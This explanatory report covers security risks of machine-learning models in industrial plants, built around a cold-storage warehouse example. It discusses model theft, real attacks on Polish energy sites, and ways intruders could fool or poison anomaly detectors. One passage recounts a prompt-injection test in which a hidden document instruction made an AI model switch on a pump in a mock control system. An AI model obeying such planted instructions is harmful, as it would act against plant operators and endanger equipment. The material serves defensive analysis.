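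An intruder can cause all three without being able to move a valve. Encrypting a server stops operators from sending commands, but it doesn't let anyone else send them. Conversely, someone with a stolen login can change a compressor's setpoint while the operator's screen and controls work normally. The operator may then notice the change and reverse it, which is why Stuxnet also falsified the display.

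### Two ways from the model to the machinery

If the plant lets the demand model change setpoints, anyone who controls the model's server can change them too. The supervisory system cannot easily distinguish an intruder's commands from the model's, because both come from the same account on the same machine. This is a conventional attack, since the intruder can ignore the model and send any number in place of its forecast.

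The model's server has network connections to the historian and perhaps to the supervisory system, and it stores passwords for them. An intruder on the server may be able to use these to reach an engineer's workstation or a controller, even if the model only displays a forecast. CISA advises owners to have the plant send data outwards to the model, so that the AI system does not become "a persistent attack path into OT".

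A read-only restriction still holds after an intrusion if the supervisory system rejects commands from the model's account. But if the model is read-only just because nobody wrote the code to send setpoints, the intruder can write that code. Many older controllers make this easier because they accept commands from any machine that can reach them.

### What an intruder gains in the warehouse

In this example, the warehouse needs 700 kW of cooling on a warm afternoon. The compressor controllers accept cooling targets between 300 and 900 kW, and a thermostat in the controllers takes over when the warehouse reaches −19 °C. The table shows what an intruder could do with each of the three powers a model may have, and with access to the controllers themselves.

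| What the intruder can use | Likely worst result | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A model that informs | Staff stop a healthy compressor or keep a failing one running | Staff who check the machine |
| A model that recommends | The operator accepts a target of 300 kW | The operator, the permitted range, the thermostat |
| A model that writes | Cooling falls to 300 kW without anyone's approval | The permitted range, the thermostat |
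| The controllers themselves | Cooling stops | The safety trip, but only if pressure rises too high |

If the model can write to the control system, the intruder can leave the cold store 400 kW short of cooling, which warms it by about 0.27 °C an hour. The thermostat takes over after 3.75 hours. Without a thermostat, the store would reach the −18 °C limit after 7.5 hours.

An intruder who can change the controllers' program can remove both the permitted range and the thermostat. With no cooling, the store warms to −18 °C in about 4.3 hours. The limits in the controllers therefore protect well against misuse of the model's permission, but they don't help much if the intruder uses the model's server to reach the controllers.

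The separate safety trip keeps working in every case, but it guards only against high refrigerant pressure and does not keep food cold. An intruder could exploit it by slowing the fans that carry heat away from the refrigerant, which would raise the pressure until the trip cut power to the compressor. The store would then start to warm even though the trip had worked as designed.

### The attack on Polish energy sites

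In Poland on 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, intruders attacked at least 30 wind and solar farms, a large heat and power plant and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency response team, calls the attacks purely destructive and compares them to arson.

The farms' firewalls had remote-access portals that faced the internet and didn't require a second login step. From there, the intruders reached the substations that connect the farms to the grid, where much of the equipment still had default passwords. They loaded corrupted software onto some of the controllers and deleted files on others. They also reset the devices that carry messages to the grid company and gave them unreachable network addresses, which slowed the repair. They seem to have automated at least part of this work, since they damaged devices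 in order of network address.

The companies that run the local grids lost contact with the farms and could no longer control them remotely, but the farms kept generating electricity. In this report's terms, the companies suffered a loss of view and a loss of control. The intruders didn't take over generation, though CERT Polska thinks they had enough access to interrupt it. Even if all 30 farms had stopped, the national grid would have remained stable.

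The intruders spent months stealing logins and studying the industrial systems at the heat and power plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers. They then used a program to try to destroy the data on the plant's computers. Security software detected the program altering decoy files and stopped it on more than 100 machines where it was already running. A second attempt the same day also failed.

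The attackers got furthest at a smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* took more than three months, partly because the attackers had destroyed the device they came in through. They went from a wind farm's firewall to its mobile-network router, which gave them access to a private mobile network that the grid company used to communicate with its sites. A misconfiguration let devices at different sites connect to one another, including a controller at the heat plant that had a factory-set password.

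After a week of exploring the plant's network, the intruders stopped several controllers and locked them with a password. A steam turbine and the water-treatment system shut down. The intruders briefly took control from the operators, who reset the controllers and reloaded their programs from backups while the intruders were still in the network. Customers kept their heat and electricity. The plant's owner at first blamed maintenance contractors.

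No step on this route went through a machine-learning model. The only trace of AI CERT Polska described was in the attackers' tools. A language model had probably written part of the program they used to destroy files at the manufacturing company, and the program's method was slower than overwriting each file.

Investigators disagree about who was responsible. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blames Static Tundra, a group linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while Dragos and the security company ESET, with moderate confidence, blame a different group. Dragos calls that group Electrum and sees overlaps with Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence.

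### Mapping control loops

An attacker can stop a controller with little knowledge of the process, but needs much more to make the process misbehave in a chosen way. Some groups have been collecting that knowledge.

A control loop consists of the sensor, controller and actuator that hold one quantity at its setpoint. In the warehouse, one loop links a room's thermometer, the controller and the drive that sets the compressor motor's speed. An intruder who finds a motor drive on a network knows only that it can speed up or slow down some motor. By mapping the loop, the intruder learns what the motor does, which readings will change and who will see them.

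Kamacite's 2025 survey of US industrial devices followed this pattern. According to Dragos (2026), the group systematically scanned whole control loops. Voltzite went deeper, entering US pipeline operations through mobile-network gateways and then moving to engineers' workstations. There it used the engineering software to extract configuration files and alarm data, looking for the conditions that would make a process shut down. In the warehouse, this would mean finding the pressure at which the safety trip cuts power.

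Dragos does not report that either group disrupted a US process. It did raise Voltzite to Stage 2 of the ICS Cyber Kill Chain, but that stage includes developing and testing an attack, so the rating doesn't mean that Voltzite has carried one out. Dragos saw no ransomware group reach Stage 2 in the second quarter of 2026.

Adopting machine learning may make this mapping easier. Voltzite had to search for alarm data and configuration files, whereas a model's training data holds readings from many loops in one place. CISA warns that attackers can use this centralised data to target a more specific physical effect.

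### When several models act together

The best way to attack one model may depend on what the rest of the system will do next. In *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems*, Choi, Alfeld and Ma (2026) analyze this for systems that combine several models. They represent the system as a set of states, such as a self-driving car's "lane keeping", "passing" and "stopped". In each state, certain models choose the next action, which may move the system to another state. The attacker wants the system to reach a particular state as soon as possible.

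The attacker can't always fool the models. Let α be the probability that an attempt in state s succeeds in forcing the action a† that the attacker has chosen. If it fails, the system behaves normally. The probability of moving from s to another state s′ is then

α × 1[a† leads to s′] + (1 − α) × P(s′ | s, no attack),

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. The attacker earns a reward for reaching the target state, and the reward counts for less the later it comes. This makes the problem a Markov decision process, for which standard methods can calculate the best action in every state.

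In the paper's main example, the attacker wants to stop a self-driving car by exploiting a weakness in its camera. If the car tends to brake for hazards, tricking the camera into seeing a small obstacle is enough. If the car tends to change lanes instead, it will drive around the obstacle, so the attacker has to use the same weakness to fake a blockage across several lanes.

Something similar could happen in the warehouse if its owner let all three models act without approval. Suppose an attacker who can falsify some readings wants to stop all cooling, and gets one attempt at each of two steps:

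| First step | Chance | Second step | Chance | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fool the demand model into reducing cooling | 60% | Fool the anomaly detector into a full shutdown | 10% | 6% |
| Fool the fault model into stopping one compressor | 30% | Fool it into stopping the other | 40% | 12% |

The fault model is the attacker's better target, even though it is harder to fool in the first step. If the owner reduces the chance that the fault model will stop a second compressor from 40% to 10%, the attacker's chance of success by that route drops to 3%. The demand model then becomes the better target, although neither model has become easier or harder to fool in the first step. An engineer who tested each model separately would miss this change.

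Choi and colleagues describe their paper as work in progress. They haven't tested the method on an industrial plant, and they leave out attempts that go wrong and cause an unintended third action. They also assume that the attacker knows all the system's states and the chance of success in each. An attacker would probably have to collect much of this knowledge through the kind of mapping that Voltzite does.

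An intruder who controls the warehouse's shared server doesn't need to fool the models, because the intruder can replace their outputs. In the formula, α becomes 1 for every action the models may take, and the best attack is the shortest path to the target state. The intruder is still limited to actions that the controllers allow. A rule in the controllers that prevents a model from ever stopping both compressors would block that path, however many models the intruder had taken over.

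### AI agents with access to plant tools

The models discussed so far produce a number, and the plant's engineers decide in advance what that number can change. An AI agent built on a language model chooses its own actions from those its tools allow. Developers often connect these tools through the model context protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to use outside software. If one of the tools can write to a supervisory system, the agent can change the state of the plant.

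*From Prompt to Plant Shutdown* (veganmosfet, 2025) describes a July 2025 test by an independent researcher, who used an open-source MCP connector and a simple mock-up of a supervisory system. In the scenario, an engineer had tired of approving requests and had told the assistant to always accept them. The researcher hid an instruction in a document and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to summarise the document. The assistant wrote a normal summary and also switched on a pump in the mock-up.

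The attack exploited the model's failure to separate the text it was reading from the instructions it should follow, so it was model-specific. It did not involve a flaw in the connector or a stolen password. It also shows that an outsider can influence equipment through an agent with write access, without breaking into the plant's network. The test used no real machinery, though, and a newer model might have ignored the instruction.

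Controllers can still reject an agent's requests. According to Control Design's *What is model context protocol?*, the connector takes roughly 10 to 100 milliseconds to translate a request, while the fast control loop has to run in under 10 milliseconds. The agent therefore stays outside the loop, and engineers can keep their usual interlocks and value checks in the controller. An interlock blocks an action under certain conditions. For example, it can prevent a pump from starting while its outlet valve is closed. These checks work whether the request results from an agent's mistake or comes from an intruder who has taken over the connector.

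Security agents may give intruders another route to the machinery. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a research agent, trained on 14 days of network traffic, that uses six packet counts to decide whether to reboot a live process. If a plant let such an agent act alone, an intruder who could produce the right traffic might be able to make it interrupt the process without access to a controller.

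No public account seems to describe an attacker misusing a plant's own AI agent in a real incident. The documented cases involve attackers who brought their own AI, such as the one who used Claude against the Monterrey water utility. In its analysis of that case, Dragos said it had not observed attackers using autonomous AI to disrupt infrastructure.

### Does AI widen an intruder's reach?

The argument that it does has four premises:

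1. An ordinary intruder can reach the server that runs the model.
2. That server may change settings, or it has a network path to something that may.
3. Without the model, the intruder would not have had this permission or path.
4. The controllers accept enough of the intruder's commands for them to do harm.

Given the routes described earlier, it is reasonable to accept that intruders can reach the model's server. Whether the server has any permission or path they could use to control the machinery varies from plant to plant, and few companies have checked. The harm depends on the limits in the controllers, which in the warehouse slow or stop the damage.

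The main objection to the third premise is that an intruder who can command a controller directly has no use for the model. The intruders in Poland reached the controllers without using a model and stopped a turbine. In August 2026, US agencies warned of a campaign that also targets controllers directly. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks* (Greig, 2026) reports that unidentified attackers were searching the internet for exposed Siemens controllers in the United States and preparing attacks on them with AI-written scripts disguised as monitoring tools.

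Reaching a controller isn't always enough to control the machinery, however. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PLCBench*, gave AI agents network access to four commercial controllers, each connected in turn to four simulated processes. The agents knew what physical result to cause, but not how the controller was programmed or which of its values mattered. They caused a lasting effect in 75 of 240 runs, or 31%. In 98 runs they failed to read any valid data from the controller. In another 62 they changed a value that the process depended on but couldn't sustain the effect long enough.

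Once an agent had changed a relevant value, having more information about the process raised its success rate from 44% to 64%. A model's server could give an intruder that information, because it receives live readings from many sensors. But an intruder could also get it from the historian or an operator's screen, so a plant without machine learning might not be much safer.

Attackers' tools may also be making this advantage less important. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, October 2026) describes tests that the consultancy Booz Allen ran in an isolated industrial laboratory. The AI models met every objective in eight scenarios and reached a control network from the edge of the company's network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells security services, and its tasks differed from those in *PLCBench*, so the two success rates aren't directly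 comparable.

The objection is strongest for badly protected plants, where an intruder can probably reach the controllers with or without a model. These may be most plants, given how often Dragos finds poor separation between IT and OT. The third premise is more plausible in a well-separated plant whose owner opens a new connection for a model or lets it write setpoints, because that may be the only way in. If the warehouse's controllers accepted commands only from the supervisory server, connecting the demand model to them would let an intruder on the model's server command the controllers, which nobody could have done before with a stolen office password.

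## Theft of process data and models

An intruder on a cold-storage warehouse's model server can do harm just by copying the files there. Nothing stops working, so the owner may never notice. Restoring a backup doesn't help, because the thief still has the copy.

### What there is to steal

The table sorts the material by what it reveals and how quickly it loses value. The last column gives rough estimates for the warehouse.

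| Material | Example | What it reveals | How long it stays useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering documents | Controller programs, network diagrams | How the plant works, and the pressure at which the safety trip cuts power | Years, until the owner rebuilds something |
| Sensor history | Two years of temperatures and pressures | How the plant behaves and when it is busy | Days for a single reading, years for the patterns |
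| Training set | The history joined to delivery bookings and breakdown labels | The same patterns, plus what the readings looked like before each breakdown | About as long as the compressors last |
| Model file | The anomaly detector's parameters | What the plant treats as normal | Until retraining changes the model substantially |

CISA divides plant data in a similar way. It says engineering configuration data, which includes network diagrams, equipment lists, controller logic and safety documents, has "enduring value". A company can't change its pipework as quickly as it can change a stolen password. CISA classes measurements such as temperature, pressure and flow as ephemeral data. The controller used the cold room's reading of −19.4 °C for only a few seconds.

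A data historian's archive is less ephemeral than a single reading. Two years of readings from a refrigerated warehouse show when it is full and how fast its rooms warm when the compressors stop. A saboteur could use the warming rate to work out how long an attack has to last, and that rate stays accurate until the owner changes the building or its contents.

CISA also warns that a model trained on short-lived data may store it "statistically" for longer. In the warehouse, the clearest traces would be in the settings that scale the model's inputs. If they convert vibration of 0 to 10 millimetres per second into 0 to 1, the 10 is probably the highest reading in the training data. The demand model's parameters reflect the warehouse's working week, including the hours when deliveries increase demand. Some simple models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, store the training examples themselves.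 An owner who deletes old readings to keep them confidential may therefore have to delete some models too.

### Data gathered in one place

Before the warehouse had any models, it kept sensor readings in the historian, repair records in a maintenance system and delivery bookings on the office network. A training program needs all three together, so somebody copies them into one folder.

The folder is worth more to a thief than the same data in three places because the warehouse's engineers have already worked out how the records fit together. Someone who stole the raw records would have to work out, for example, that two tags with different names belong to the same thermometer. The engineers have also labelled the weeks before each breakdown, so the thief can learn what a failing compressor looks like.

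Suppose an intruder has a 20% chance of getting into each of the three systems, and success in one doesn't affect the others. The chance of getting into all three is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

If the folder is as easy to reach as any one of the systems, the chance of getting everything rises to at least 20%. The actual increase is usually smaller, because one administrator's login often opens all three systems already. It is largest in a company that had properly separated the systems.

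Training data is also copied to other places. An engineer may keep an extract on a laptop, and a supplier may hold another in its data centre, along with data from other customers. CISA advises owners to find out where their training data is and who can see it. It notes that owners may not want suppliers to train models on operational data, which can include intellectual property. It also notes that a supplier based abroad may have to obey orders from its government.

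### Copying a model or rebuilding it

Copying a model file takes seconds. A neural network with 100,000 parameters, at four bytes each, takes up 0.4 megabytes. The sensor readings used to train it could fill about 50 gigabytes, if 500 sensors reported every ten seconds for two years at 16 bytes per reading. A security tool that flags unusually large transfers might catch the theft of the readings but would miss that of the model.

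A stolen model file may be of little use alone. A detector that takes 40 numbers in a fixed order is hard to use without knowing which sensor supplies each number and how the plant scales it. The thief therefore also needs the data-preparation program and its settings, which are often on the same server.

An attacker who can't reach the model file may be able to rebuild the model from its answers. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 papers that do this to image classifiers, models that sort pictures into categories. The attacker sends pictures to the original model and records its answers, then uses both to train a new model, called a substitute, to answer as the original does.

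The attacker's success depends partly on these conditions:

- **Pictures.** The best are similar to the ones the original model learned from. Unrelated pictures can also work, and some attacks use only artificial ones.
- **Answers.** A model that returns probabilities, such as "93% sound, 7% cracked", gives away more than one that returns only "sound".
- **Design.** An attacker who knows the original's architecture can use the same one, which makes attacks developed on the substitute more likely to work on the original.
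- **A head start.** A substitute that begins as a public, already trained model may perform better than one trained from nothing.

Most of the experiments used fewer than 50,000 queries. Attacks with only artificial pictures usually needed millions.

Let f be the original model and f̂ the substitute. Accuracy is the share of test inputs that the substitute gets right. Fidelity is the share on which the two models agree:

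fidelity = (1/N) × (1[f̂(x₁) = f(x₁)] + … + 1[f̂(x_N) = f(x_N)]),

where N is the number of test inputs and 1[…], as before, is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one.

Suppose the original and the substitute each correctly judge 90% of compressors as healthy or failing. Fidelity is 100% if they make the same mistakes, but only 80% if they never make the same mistake. A competitor who wants a working fault model cares about accuracy, while a saboteur cares more about fidelity because they hope to exploit the original's mistakes.

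Oliynyk and colleagues also discuss transferability, the share of inputs crafted to fool the substitute model that fool the original too. Papers measure it in such different ways that their scores can't be compared.

These results apply only loosely to industrial models. Of the 47 papers, 45 used at least one of a few standard collections of small pictures, such as handwritten digits or clothing. One attack that used random noise as its queries worked on digits but failed on small colour photographs. A weld-inspection camera is the closest industrial equivalent. If it takes 15 pictures a second, an intruder who could see the pictures and the inspection results would collect 50,000 examples in under an hour. But if one weld in 1,000 is bad, only about 50 would show a defect, which is probably too few to learn from.

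The warehouse's demand model makes 96 forecasts a day, so collecting 50,000 would take about 17 months. An intruder may need far fewer. If the model is a linear regression with 20 inputs, it has 21 unknown parameters, and 21 exact forecasts are enough to calculate them all, provided the inputs vary enough between forecasts. If the historian stores past forecasts with the readings, two years of records contain about 70,000 examples, which the intruder can use to train a substitute without querying the model.

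Rebuilding a model by querying it makes most sense when the model runs in a supplier's data centre and the intruder has only a customer's stolen login. A competitor could also become a customer and send queries under its own name, though limits on the number of queries would slow it down. The supplier could lose a lot. Oliynyk and colleagues point out that the law protects models as trade secrets, and a leak may end that protection.

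### What a thief can do with a copy

Someone who obtains a stolen model can use it for its original purpose. A fault model for a common type of compressor might work for anyone who owns that type, but the warehouse's demand model is nearly useless in another building.

A copy of a model is useful to an attacker mainly because it lets them test the model without limit and without the owner seeing. The live demand model makes 35,040 forecasts a year. An ordinary computer running a copy 1,000 times a second would make that many in 35 seconds, using any inputs the attacker chose.

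A copy of an anomaly detector helps an attacker more by keeping failed attempts secret than by making attempts faster. If the live detector catches 90% of an attacker's early attempts at false readings, and the attempts are independent, the chance of making three without an alarm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. With a copy, the attacker can fail thousands of times and send the plant only the readings that worked. Someone who has the actual model file can also calculate which sensor to change next, as the attackers who knew the detector did in Erba's experiments on the Singapore water plant.

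A copy of the detector lets an attacker predict how the detector will respond to planned readings, but not whether the machinery can produce them or whether an operator will become suspicious. The attacker also needs the plant's alarm threshold, which may be in a separate settings file. A substitute built from the detector's outputs may be least reliable near that threshold, where the attacker most needs it to be accurate.

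Retraining a detector makes a stolen copy of the old version less useful to an attacker, but the copy may still help. If the new version is trained on mostly the same readings, it will probably separate normal from abnormal in much the same way, and inputs that evade one model often evade a similar one.

### Theft for extortion

Criminals already steal a great deal of industrial data. Dragos reports that theft-only extortion in the second quarter of 2026 caused victims no downtime but exposed their customers, suppliers and partners through leaked schematics, specifications and passwords. The attack on Foxconn did disrupt production, and Nitrogen claimed to have taken similar files, including technical drawings and network layouts for major technology clients.

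It is unclear how far extortion has shifted from encryption to theft. VPN Central's *Google warns ransomware actors are shifting tactics as profits fall* reports Google's finding that theft-only cases rose from about 2% of financially motivated incidents in 2020 to more than 15% in 2025. Sophos' *Manufacturing Industry Blocks More Ransomware Attempts, While Adversaries Shift to Data Theft* (2025) reports that 40% of attacks on manufacturers ended in encryption. But Sophos' *State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), which isn't limited to manufacturing, gives 56%, up from 50% a year earlier.

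Falling ransom payments may be pushing some gangs toward data theft without encryption and others back toward encryption. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q2 2026* (2026) reports that the payment rate fell from 85% in 2019 to about 23%. *Ransomware Trends in 2026 Shift Toward Data Extortion Without File Encryption* (2026), from Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, reports a fall from 76% to 28%. It explains that victims with good backups have less reason to pay for a decryption key, while theft is faster and quieter than encryption and gives the gang data it can sell. But victims may also be growing less willing to pay to keep stolen data private. Coveware's *why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) describes the fifth mass theft by a group called CL0P, which developed its method in 2021, when such extortion was still new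 and worked very well. If theft now brings in less money, gangs have a reason to return to encryption.

Stolen process data gives a ransomware gang leverage only if someone would object to its publication. A drug company might pay to keep its mixing times secret, for example, but two years of freezer temperatures could be published without embarrassing anyone.

### One victim's files used against another

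The ransomware group The Gentlemen has used data from one victim in an attack on another. The evidence comes from the group's internal chats, which leaked in May 2026 and are analysed in Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke…The Gentlemen* (2026).

In April, a software consultancy in the United Kingdom reported a breach and said the intruders had accessed only typical business data, such as contacts and contracts. In a draft ransom letter, the group claimed to have much more, including login credentials and details of customers' systems. According to the chats, the group used the stolen files before and during an attack on a company in Turkey. One was an internal document about the consultancy's work for that company.

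The group also used the connection to put pressure on both firms. It named the consultancy as its "access broker" on its leak site and planned to encourage the Turkish company to take legal action. The "access broker" claim was at least partly misleading, since Check Point Research found that the attackers had entered through a vulnerable VPN device. They learned more about their target from the stolen files, but there is no sign that they used the files to get in.

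Dragos calls this reuse a practice of the group, but Check Point Research documents only one case and describes neither company as industrial. There may be other cases, because the researchers obtained only about 44 megabytes of a leak that is probably 16 gigabytes.

The same method would suit industrial targets. An engineering firm that has programmed the controllers of 30 plants holds drawings and network layouts for all of them. In the second quarter of 2026, Dragos counted 90 ransomware incidents at firms that do engineering work on control systems and 27 at makers of control-system equipment.

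Criminals would still have to make sense of what they stole. Members of The Gentlemen discussed using a language model on their own computers to sort stolen data, but one said, "I have no idea how to do that, but I think it's possible." It is surely possible, since Claude identified an industrial gateway for the Monterrey attacker without being asked.

### Azurite and the theft of alarm data

Spies were collecting information about control systems long before plants adopted machine learning. CISA's *Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures of Indicted State-Sponsored Russian Cyber Actors* describes Havex, malware that Russian state hackers used in the early 2010s. It gathered details of industrial devices through OPC, a standard for exchanging data between equipment from different manufacturers. The hackers only wanted information, but Havex could accidentally crash common OPC software. A crash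 would have cut off the data feed to any model that received its readings through OPC.

A group that Dragos calls Azurite takes more detailed material. Dragos' profile, *AZURITE*, says the group has been active since 2021 and enters through VPNs, firewalls and other internet-facing devices. It then moves to engineers' workstations and copies alarm data, controller configurations, operator-screen data and process information. SecurityWeek reports that it also takes network diagrams. The group works slowly to avoid detection and sends its traffic through hijacked home and small-office routers.

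Dragos argues that the stolen data is useful only for disrupting operations, and that a plant should treat any sign of Azurite as preparation for a destructive attack. SecurityWeek says the group may be trying to steal intellectual property. Azurite's targets fit both explanations. Carmakers and drug companies have production methods worth copying, but an electricity company has fewer, and its alarm settings would be more useful to a saboteur than to a competitor.

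Cyber Daily, an Australian news site that describes Azurite as linked to China, reports that the group is not believed to have reached Stage 2 of the ICS Cyber Kill Chain. Its motive is still unclear, because it could pass the files it steals to another group. Dragos thinks Azurite shares tasks and targets with Voltzite, which has taken similar files and which Dragos places in Stage 2. A plant that finds Azurite on an engineer's workstation should probably prepare for sabotage, because being unprepared for it would do more harm than preparing unnecessarily.

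None of these accounts mentions the theft of a trained industrial model, and the intruders who broke into AI software such as LiteLLM took passwords and computing power. This is only weak evidence that no such theft has happened. An intruder who copies an engineer's entire project folder may take a model without knowing it, and the victim will probably disclose publicly only that the attackers accessed some technical files.

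## Whether intrusions lead on to attacks on the model itself

An intruder who copies the cold-storage warehouse's anomaly detector could use the copy to design false readings that get past the original. If intruders often do this, a plant that finds one on its network should expect an attack on its models next. The case for expecting it rests on four premises:

1. A strong attack on an industrial model needs access or knowledge that outsiders lack.
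2. An ordinary intrusion supplies it.
3. An intruder who has it gains more by attacking the model than by simpler means.
4. This happens often.

Calling an intrusion a prelude to an attack on the model can mean that it makes the attack possible, that the intruder intends it as preparation, or that such an attack usually follows. Premises 1 and 2 are enough to support the first claim. The second also requires that intruders believe premise 3, and the third requires all four premises.

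### What outsiders can reach

In a 2023 survey, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 people who work with AI in industry what a third party could access in one of their projects. Some gave other answers or did not answer.

| What a third party might do | Possible | Not possible |
|---|---|---|
| Get at the training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| Get at the model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Send the model inputs | 39.5% | 48.1% |
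| See its outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

About 4.1% of respondents gave third parties the access needed for white-box evasion, but 34.6% gave enough for black-box evasion. Many of those models would still be hard to attack, because most of the black-box methods the survey reviewed need between 100 and 1,000 queries. About 16% of respondents allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about as many set no limit.

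Few of these people worked in plants. Health care and cybersecurity were among the largest groups, and about 9% worked in or for the car industry. Industrial models are probably more closed than the figures suggest, because a model like the warehouse's demand model has no customers who query it.

Premise 1 has exceptions. Raff and colleagues describe how researchers took apart an antivirus product from the company Cylance and worked out which file contents its machine-learning detector associated with harmless files. When they added some of those contents to malicious files, the detector classified the files as harmless. The researchers didn't have to break in anywhere, because antivirus companies sell their products to the public. A supplier that sells one fault model to 50 warehouses gives attackers a similar opportunity.

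Attackers can also guess at a plant's model. In the 2023 survey, 48.1% of respondents adapted models from outside their company, and an attacker may know the public model that a plant started from. But Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attacks with full knowledge.

Some attacks need no knowledge of the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that the most practical attacks on models that detect intruders in network traffic are simple changes made blindly. For most plant models, lack of access is probably a bigger obstacle to outsiders than lack of knowledge. An outsider can at least send traffic to a company's firewall, but can't normally change the warehouse's pressure readings. In Erba's experiments on the Singapore water plant, attackers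 who didn't know the detector still hid much of what they did, but only because they could rewrite the sensor data.

### What an intrusion adds

The survey's figures cover attackers without inside access. An intruder with an engineer's login has the same access as the engineer, which in the warehouse includes the model files, their settings and the historian.

This makes a large difference to poisoning. Most of the poisoning papers that Grosse and colleagues reviewed assume that the attacker can change 10–30% of the training data, which they consider unrealistic for an outsider. The warehouse trains its demand model on two years of readings, and 10% of that is 73 days. An attacker who had tampered with a sensor's cable would have to send false readings for 73 days and could falsify only that sensor, whereas one who could write to the historian might change 73 days of readings from every sensor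 in an afternoon.

Raff and colleagues doubt that most companies need to worry about attacks on models, but they accept that an intrusion can lead to one. They consider white-box attacks generally impractical because an attacker with that much access "probably has easier ways" to do harm. Their main exception is an attack that follows a data theft, so they think hardened models are most useful to companies that intruders have already compromised. In one of their cases, a facial-recognition service's badly configured web server let anyone obtain its training data and code. An attacker could have used these to prepare a white-box attack, but the people who found them told the company.

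Many intrusions don't give this much access. A stolen office login may not work on the warehouse's model server. If a model runs in a supplier's data centre, the intruder may be able to query it but not copy it. Premise 2 is therefore true of intruders who reach the model's server or its training data, probably a small share of all intruders.

### Fooling a detector or switching it off

The best reason to attack a plant's model after breaking in is to stay hidden. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, makes this case. It argues that a destructive attack has to manipulate the process and also keep the defenders from responding in time. Showing operators false data gives an attacker more time than blanking their screens, which makes it obvious that something is wrong. But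 if the plant has a machine-learning detector, the false data has to look normal to the detector too.

Cary and Cebul describe two attacks on such a detector. In one, the attacker uses calculated false readings to hide a change to the process, as in Erba's experiments. In the other, the attacker alters the data slightly to set off many false alarms, so that staff make the detector less sensitive or start ignoring it. They point to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a flood of alarms made it harder for operators to understand what was happening.

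The evidence for both attacks comes from laboratories. Cary and Cebul expect only advanced attackers to use machine learning in this way, and mainly those who want a specific physical result rather than general disruption. Attackers would have to repeat much of the work for each plant, and some prefer tools they can reuse. Industroyer, the malware that caused a short blackout in Kyiv in 2016, guessed the names of some devices, so its makers didn't have to map everything in advance.

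*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) argues that attackers generally choose the method that takes the least effort and still works. A gradient measures how much a model's output changes when each part of its input changes slightly, and researchers use gradients to find the most effective false inputs. Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, and found no incident that involved such inputs.

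Researchers examined data from a security company whose model detects phishing pages, which are fake websites that collect passwords. In July 2022, the model was unsure about roughly 9,000 pages, most of which were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked closely at 100 possible attacks and, according to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), found that the attackers had used simple tricks, such as cropping a page or stretching a company's logo.

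Researchers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which leaves out the attacker's time. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team needed 608. But the third-placed team submitted its solution first, and the winning team submitted last. Both teams relied only on what they knew about phishing.

These findings don't transfer directly to plants. An intruder on the warehouse's server can raise the alarm threshold and may not need to craft any inputs, whereas a phisher can't edit the detector's settings. This strengthens the case against premise 3. But careful calculation is more useful to a saboteur, who may lose months of work by setting off one alarm, than to a phisher, who can try thousands of pages with little effort.

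A simple formula shows when attacking the model pays. Let V be the value of success to the intruder, p the chance of success and c the cost, with m for the attack on the model and s for the simpler method. The attack on the model is the better choice if

(pₘ − pₛ) × V > cₘ − cₛ.

Suppose an intruder in the warehouse has an 80% chance of staying hidden by raising the threshold and a 90% chance by using calculated readings, which cost $50,000 more in expert time. The calculated readings are worth the extra cost only if success is worth more than $500,000 to the intruder. If staff check the settings every day, and this cuts the simpler method's chance to 30%, that figure falls to about $83,000. Protecting the settings therefore leaves the intruder worse off overall, but makes attacking the model more attractive relative to changing the settings.

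AI tools could lower the cost too. If they cut the extra $50,000 to $5,000, calculated readings would pay off above $50,000 even if nobody checked the settings. Apruzzese and colleagues did their work before attackers had tools like those used against the Monterrey water utility, so their cost argument may be weaker now. But the same tools also make simple attacks cheaper.

Premise 3 is false for most intruders. Ransomware gangs, for example, have to announce themselves to collect a ransom, so a long, hidden attack on a process is of little use to them. The premise is plausible for a state that wants to damage a plant slowly, if the plant has a detector, staff act on its alarms and the intruder can't just change the detector's settings.

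### What the incident collections contain

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI, had 33 case studies in September 2025, according to *Updates* (MITRE, 2025). These are not necessarily incidents, since CTID (2024), the MITRE centre that helps to expand the catalogue, says the cases it added came from real attacks or realistic exercises.

One case resembles an intrusion that leads to an attack on the model. The security company Trend Micro submitted a study of how a software supply chain compromise "could" poison a model during development. It describes the study as "based on a real-world scenario", which does not necessarily mean that anyone carried out the attack.

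MITRE now also grades the evidence for each technique. A technique is "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. Each grade applies to a single step. Two realized techniques may come from different incidents, so their grades don't show that anyone used one after the other. In May 2026, Cunningham and Dotter reported that the catalogue had more than 20 new case studies.

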